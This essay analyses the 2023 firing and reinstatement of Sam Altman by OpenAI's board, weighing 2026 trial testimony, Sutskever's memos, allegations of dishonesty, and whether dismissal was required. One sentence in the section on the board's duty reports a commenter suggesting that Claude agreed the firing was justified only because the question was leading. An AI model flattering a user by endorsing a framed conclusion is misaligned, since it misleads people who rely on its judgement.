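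Press reports of the trial differ on what Sutskever did during that year. The headline of The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests a long effort to collect evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. The second account fits his deposition better, since he said there that he collected his supporting screenshots after the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked for them.

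Sutskever's support for removing Toner seems odd, since he needed her vote against Altman. He may have disliked the paper. If the McCauley allegation is true, he may also have supported her removal because he thought Toner had lost the support of her own side, then changed his mind when he learned she hadn't. In that case, Altman's manoeuvre would have contributed directly to his own firing, but Sutskever has not said when he supported her removal or why he stopped.

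Sutskever badly misjudged how the staff would react. Hagey wrote that he had expected them to cheer, but Sutskever testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or else the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book excerpt. Sutskever signed the employees' letter that Monday and later voted to reinstate Altman.

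Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News. He gave much the same reason for removing Altman in the first place. "I didn't want it to be destroyed," he said, according to Wang's report from the courtroom. Money is another possible motive, because his stake in OpenAI was at risk that weekend. He testified that he had not been concerned about losing it, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth at the time.

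Sutskever reversed his position on the firing, but at the trial he still said that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", according to 93.5 The Lloyd.

### Did Altman start it?

Sutskever wanted to remove Altman long before anyone quarrelled over the Toner paper, and the independent directors may also have been considering it by then. Toner said in her podcast interview that they had discussed dismissal for more than a month before they acted, so since about mid-October. Time dates Altman's attempt to push her off the board to late October. If both dates are right, the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman when he tried to remove Toner, though "more than a month" is too loose to make the order certain. The directors tried hard to keep their discussions secret, and nothing in the published testimony suggests that Altman knew of them. He and the directors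 may each have acted without knowing the other's plans.

Time's sources also said that the attempt to remove Toner from the board was one of several incidents that convinced the four directors they could not trust Altman, but that it did not spur the decision to fire him.

A LessWrong reader made a good objection about this weakness in November 2023. The New York Times had reported the paper, the email and the talk of removing Toner, but had never stated that these caused the firing, and the post depended on the implication that they had. The reader also distrusted the newspaper because they thought one of its reporters had treated the blogger Scott Alexander badly. This second objection matters less, since later reporting and Sutskever's testimony have supported what the Times did state.

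Another reader praised Mowshowitz for separating what he knew from what he inferred, but objected to one claim, "Altman started it". This reader wrote that nobody outside knew who had started it, and that most of the people involved might not know either. The testimony supports this doubt. Altman made the first known attempt to change the board that autumn, but Sutskever had been waiting only for the votes to make his own.

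The quarrel over Toner may still help to explain why the directors moved in November. With Sutskever on their side, they led by four votes to two, the smallest possible majority on a board of six, and he had already agreed with Altman once about removing Toner. If Altman had won him back, the directors would have lost their majority and their chance to act. Some readers could not see the urgency because Toner's seat was safe as long as Sutskever sided with the directors.

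## Whether the board had cause, and whether firing was the right use of its power

The directors had a reason to hurry because they feared losing their majority, but they also needed a reason to fire Altman. Mowshowitz had guessed that there were many small deceptions but no decisive one.

The guess was good. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz report that Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes contain no smoking gun, only "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the allegations are petty, such as that Altman offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream.

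Mowshowitz no longer thinks every allegation was minor, least of all the alleged lie to Sutskever about McCauley. Several of the others are more serious than a muddled job offer.

### Five allegations

Most of these became public in Hagey's March 2025 account, which Mowshowitz summarised. According to DW, Musk's lawyer asked Altman at the trial in May 2026 whether he had misled people in business, and Altman replied "I do not think so".

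**The launch of ChatGPT.** Altman did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Khaleej Times reports that Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such tie to him. Since OpenAI had meant the release as a low-key preview, the omission looks much worse now than it would have at the time.

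**The GPT-4 features.** OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was meant to review new models before release. According to Hagey, Altman said the board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. This is more serious than the ChatGPT omission because Altman allegedly made a false statement about safety that a director could check. He may have been careless rather than dishonest, but either would have been a problem for the directors.

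Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Farrow and Marantz report that an employee pulled McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test. In 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had allowed the test, but the New Yorker passage he quoted a year later supports only the charge that Altman kept quiet about it. Mowshowitz also thinks the test may have permanently affected later AI systems, because accounts of the chatbot's behaviour entered their training data, but the directors could hardly have held that against Altman in 2023.

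Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund and, according to Hagey, had not told the board. He said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. The board had good reason to want to know, because OpenAI judged its directors' independence by their financial stakes. At the trial, Molo made the related complaint that Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest through another company when he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Speaking about his outside investments generally, Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice.

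**The review of GPT-4 Turbo.** Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the joint safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Hagey had already reported that Kwon denied saying the model did not need that review.

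Molo contended that Altman then released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and Mowshowitz also wrote as though the model had skipped the panel. But Murati testified that she made sure the model went through the panel as a precaution. She is the better authority because she was in charge of the technology. If she is right, Altman's statement did no damage because she didn't rely on it. She can't know, though, whether he had simply misunderstood Kwon.

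The New Yorker's investigation added a sixth item: when Altman became chief executive, he agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. The other directors were alarmed when they later learned of this, since it made two of his colleagues a kind of shadow board. All three men confirmed the pact. Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic", and Altman disputed the magazine's description of it as a deal for the top job.

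### The Sutskever memos

Sutskever compiled his 52-page memo on Altman at the request of the three independent directors, and sent it to them as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He confirmed in court in 2026 that he had written this, as Ortutay and O'Brien report.

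Farrow and Marantz describe about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents. The two figures probably don't conflict, because their count covers material on both Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that he wrote a separate memo on Brockman, which would account for the other eighteen pages or so. His lawyers have a copy but had not given it to Musk's side when he testified.

The memo on Altman relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from her. She was also his source for the claim that Y Combinator, the startup investment firm Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with him. (Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputes the New Yorker's account of Altman's departure.) Sutskever also did not ask Brockman about a damaging claim about an earlier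 job, and testified that it hadn't occurred to him.

He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that a second-hand report should lead to further investigation. In the memo, he did suggest people for the directors to interview.

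Some of Sutskever's complaints were weak even if true. He faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Amodei's demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This is a complaint about indecision, the kind that Mowshowitz thought would have discredited a published list.

The case against Altman has become stronger since then, because Murati has now testified under oath to what the directors had only as hearsay in 2023. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023. She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other.

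Not all of the evidence came from Murati. Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals, and an employee told McCauley about India. According to Amodei's notes, Altman once denied that a contract with Microsoft contained a clause letting Microsoft block mergers, and Amodei had to read the clause aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this, and Amodei now runs a competitor. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman and was hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman denied under oath that he had created such a culture. Still, it would be strange if so many people had misunderstood him on separate occasions.

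### A board with one move

Having grounds to act didn't oblige the board to fire Altman that week. Mowshowitz begins his defence of the decision by noting that a nonprofit board has few powers. It can hire and fire the chief executive and choose its own members, but otherwise it mostly supervises. He argues that in a dispute with the chief executive, the board therefore "only has one move".

Firing a chief executive is disruptive, and one who knows this can make it more so by hiring people who are loyal to him or tying the company to a partner that would hire them. He can also bet that the board won't dare to fire him. The longer the directors wait, the more disruptive it becomes to remove him. By waiting, OpenAI's directors also risked losing Sutskever's support, without which they couldn't fire Altman.

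Readers of the post objected that employers have many options between dismissing someone and letting him do as he likes. One reader was certain that the board had already threatened to fire Altman unless he changed. Another asked why, in that case, nobody had told the New York Times about the threat and the directors hadn't mentioned it when they fired him. That silence suggests that Altman had no formal warning, as does WilmerHale's finding that the board gave him no chance to respond.

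A warning might have achieved little. One reader pointed out that, of the four directors in the majority, Toner and McCauley could rely on each other, but D'Angelo and Sutskever each made up his own mind. A warning would have given Altman time to win over either of them. Murati's experience also suggests that it might not have helped. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that in September 2022 Murati wrote down her complaints about Altman's management and apparently shared them with him directly. Hagey reported that he later brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her, until she said she would not take her feedback to the board.

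Farrow and Marantz describe a call after the firing in which the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't recall it. If he said it, the directors could reasonably have taken it as confirmation that a warning would have failed, though they had already fired him.

Filling the vacant seats would have been better than dismissing Altman on 16 November. A majority at one meeting is enough to take over such a board, and the four directors had one that night. They could have used it to appoint three new directors. On a board of nine, they could then have outvoted Altman and Brockman even if Sutskever changed his mind, provided the newcomers stayed with them. They could have investigated the memo without worrying about soon losing their majority.

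Altman would probably have fought back from inside the company, as one reader predicted in 2023. The directors would also have needed to find three willing candidates and approach them in secret, when the board had already been arguing over who should fill the seats. And Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone, might not have agreed to a slower plan. But Altman fought back anyway, against four directors, one of whom changed sides within three days. A larger board with some well-known members would have been better able to resist him. The argument that the board had only one move explains why a reprimand might fail, but Mowshowitz's own account of the board's powers also includes adding directors.

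### The silence, and what Murati knew

The directors explained themselves slightly more than people remember. In a second statement, on Sunday 19 November, they said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no example.

Besides the risk of a weak list, Mowshowitz suggested in 2023 that giving details might have caused legal trouble or made a reconciliation harder. According to Hagey's account, the directors also felt they couldn't disclose that much of their information had come from Murati. Mowshowitz writes that they never told Murati herself why they had fired Altman, even though they had just asked her to run the company. As he remarks, the need to keep her role secret doesn't explain this.

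But in text messages shown at the trial, Murati told Altman at about 2.30 on the Monday morning that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. So they had explained themselves to her within about two and a half days of the dismissal, though by then she was already trying to bring him back. Hagey may still be right about the Thursday night, when they offered her the job. Murati testified that she had pressed them for a fuller justification, so she may have found their explanation inadequate.

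Toner blames Murati for some of what followed. She testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the firing and did not want to tell her team how much her own complaints had influenced it. Murati wanted the board to legitimise its decision before she would serve as interim chief executive. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that the outcome depended on her. Toner thought only Murati's public support could legitimise the decision.

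This remark is not entirely fair. Murati testified that her criticisms were "completely management related" and that she wanted Altman to stay and lead more clearly. Her complaints didn't commit her to supporting his dismissal. The directors were counting on her, but they seem not to have found out beforehand whether she agreed with them.

### Who was willing to see OpenAI fail

Murati's messages support the post's claim that the directors were willing to see OpenAI destroyed. She told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his hands off AGI. But she was describing their position in the middle of an argument with them.

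In his messages, Altman told Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", but he also said that he and Nadella needed to prepare a "plan b". He testified that he had been hurt and angry and at first did not want to return. He later decided to go back into what he called "the burning building", on the condition that the old board leave.

By 2025 Mowshowitz had changed his mind about the directors, writing that Altman had been willing to destroy OpenAI and the board had not. The outcome fits this view better than his earlier one, since the directors gave up their seats and OpenAI survived, and it weakens his 2023 argument that the two threats were equally serious. Nobody can know whether Altman would have carried out his threat, because the directors gave way first.

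### Did the board have a duty to fire him?

In 2025 Mowshowitz went beyond saying that the firing was justified. On the facts in Hagey's article, he wrote, at least one of two things must be true: either the board had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman, or its members were "outright lying about what happened". (He also gave the article to the AI model Claude, which agreed that the firing was justified and necessary. A commenter replied that a question put that way would get a yes whether or not the article supported it.)

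The directors could have been honestly mistaken about some of the incidents, as Sutskever now accepts he might have been about GPT-4 Turbo. Even if the reports are true, the board could still have had a choice, because a duty to respond to dishonesty isn't automatically a duty to dismiss. WilmerHale, whose inquiry had weaknesses, concluded that the directors were free to fire Altman but that his conduct did not require it.

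Mowshowitz gets some support from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said a board cannot accept a chief executive giving it incomplete or unreliable information, or releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. But he was answering hypothetical questions from Musk's lawyer, at $1,500 an hour, and the premise of the one about the safety review conflicts with Murati's testimony. He said dismissal is appropriate when a chief executive is not advancing the mission, which is weaker than saying it is required.

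Lesser sanctions could have addressed several of the complaints. The directors could have made Altman give up the startup fund, required notice of major releases, and had the joint safety board report to them directly. They could have put him on leave while lawyers interviewed the people named in the memo. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, did not want him fired.

Most lesser sanctions, however, depend on the chief executive telling the truth afterwards. Directors can check safety approvals themselves, but they can't check everything, and they can't easily work with someone they believe has lied to one director about another. If the allegation about McCauley is true, it is the best argument for dismissal, because Altman would have been using dishonesty to change the board that supervised him.

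The directors therefore had good cause to lose confidence in Altman, but it is much harder to show that they had a duty to fire him on 17 November, when so much of the memo was unchecked.

### What became of the new board

Mowshowitz ended the post by insisting that the fight was not over. He hoped that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would investigate properly and appoint a larger board that had the experience and standing the old one lacked and could really check Altman. He acknowledged that they might instead conclude that Altman had been right.

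The new directors kept Altman and gave him back his board seat after the WilmerHale review. A careful board might have made the same decision, so that alone doesn't prove they failed to check him. But Altman testified that he had wanted a board that was "stable" and "would work with me", and Molo pressed him about having vetted its members, with Nadella's approval, before he agreed to return (Luciano-Adams). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team and the one Sutskever had co-led.

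By March 2025, Mowshowitz had given up hope. He wrote that Altman effectively controlled OpenAI and that Altman's assurance that the board could fire him meant very little in practice. The restructuring that October left the charity with 26 per cent of the company. Farrow and Marantz found that all but one of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board. Altman defends the result by pointing to the charity's stake, worth about $200 billion, which he does not believe he could have raised from donors.

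At the trial, Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the charity and the company it oversees, and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said he had "no present intent of doing so."
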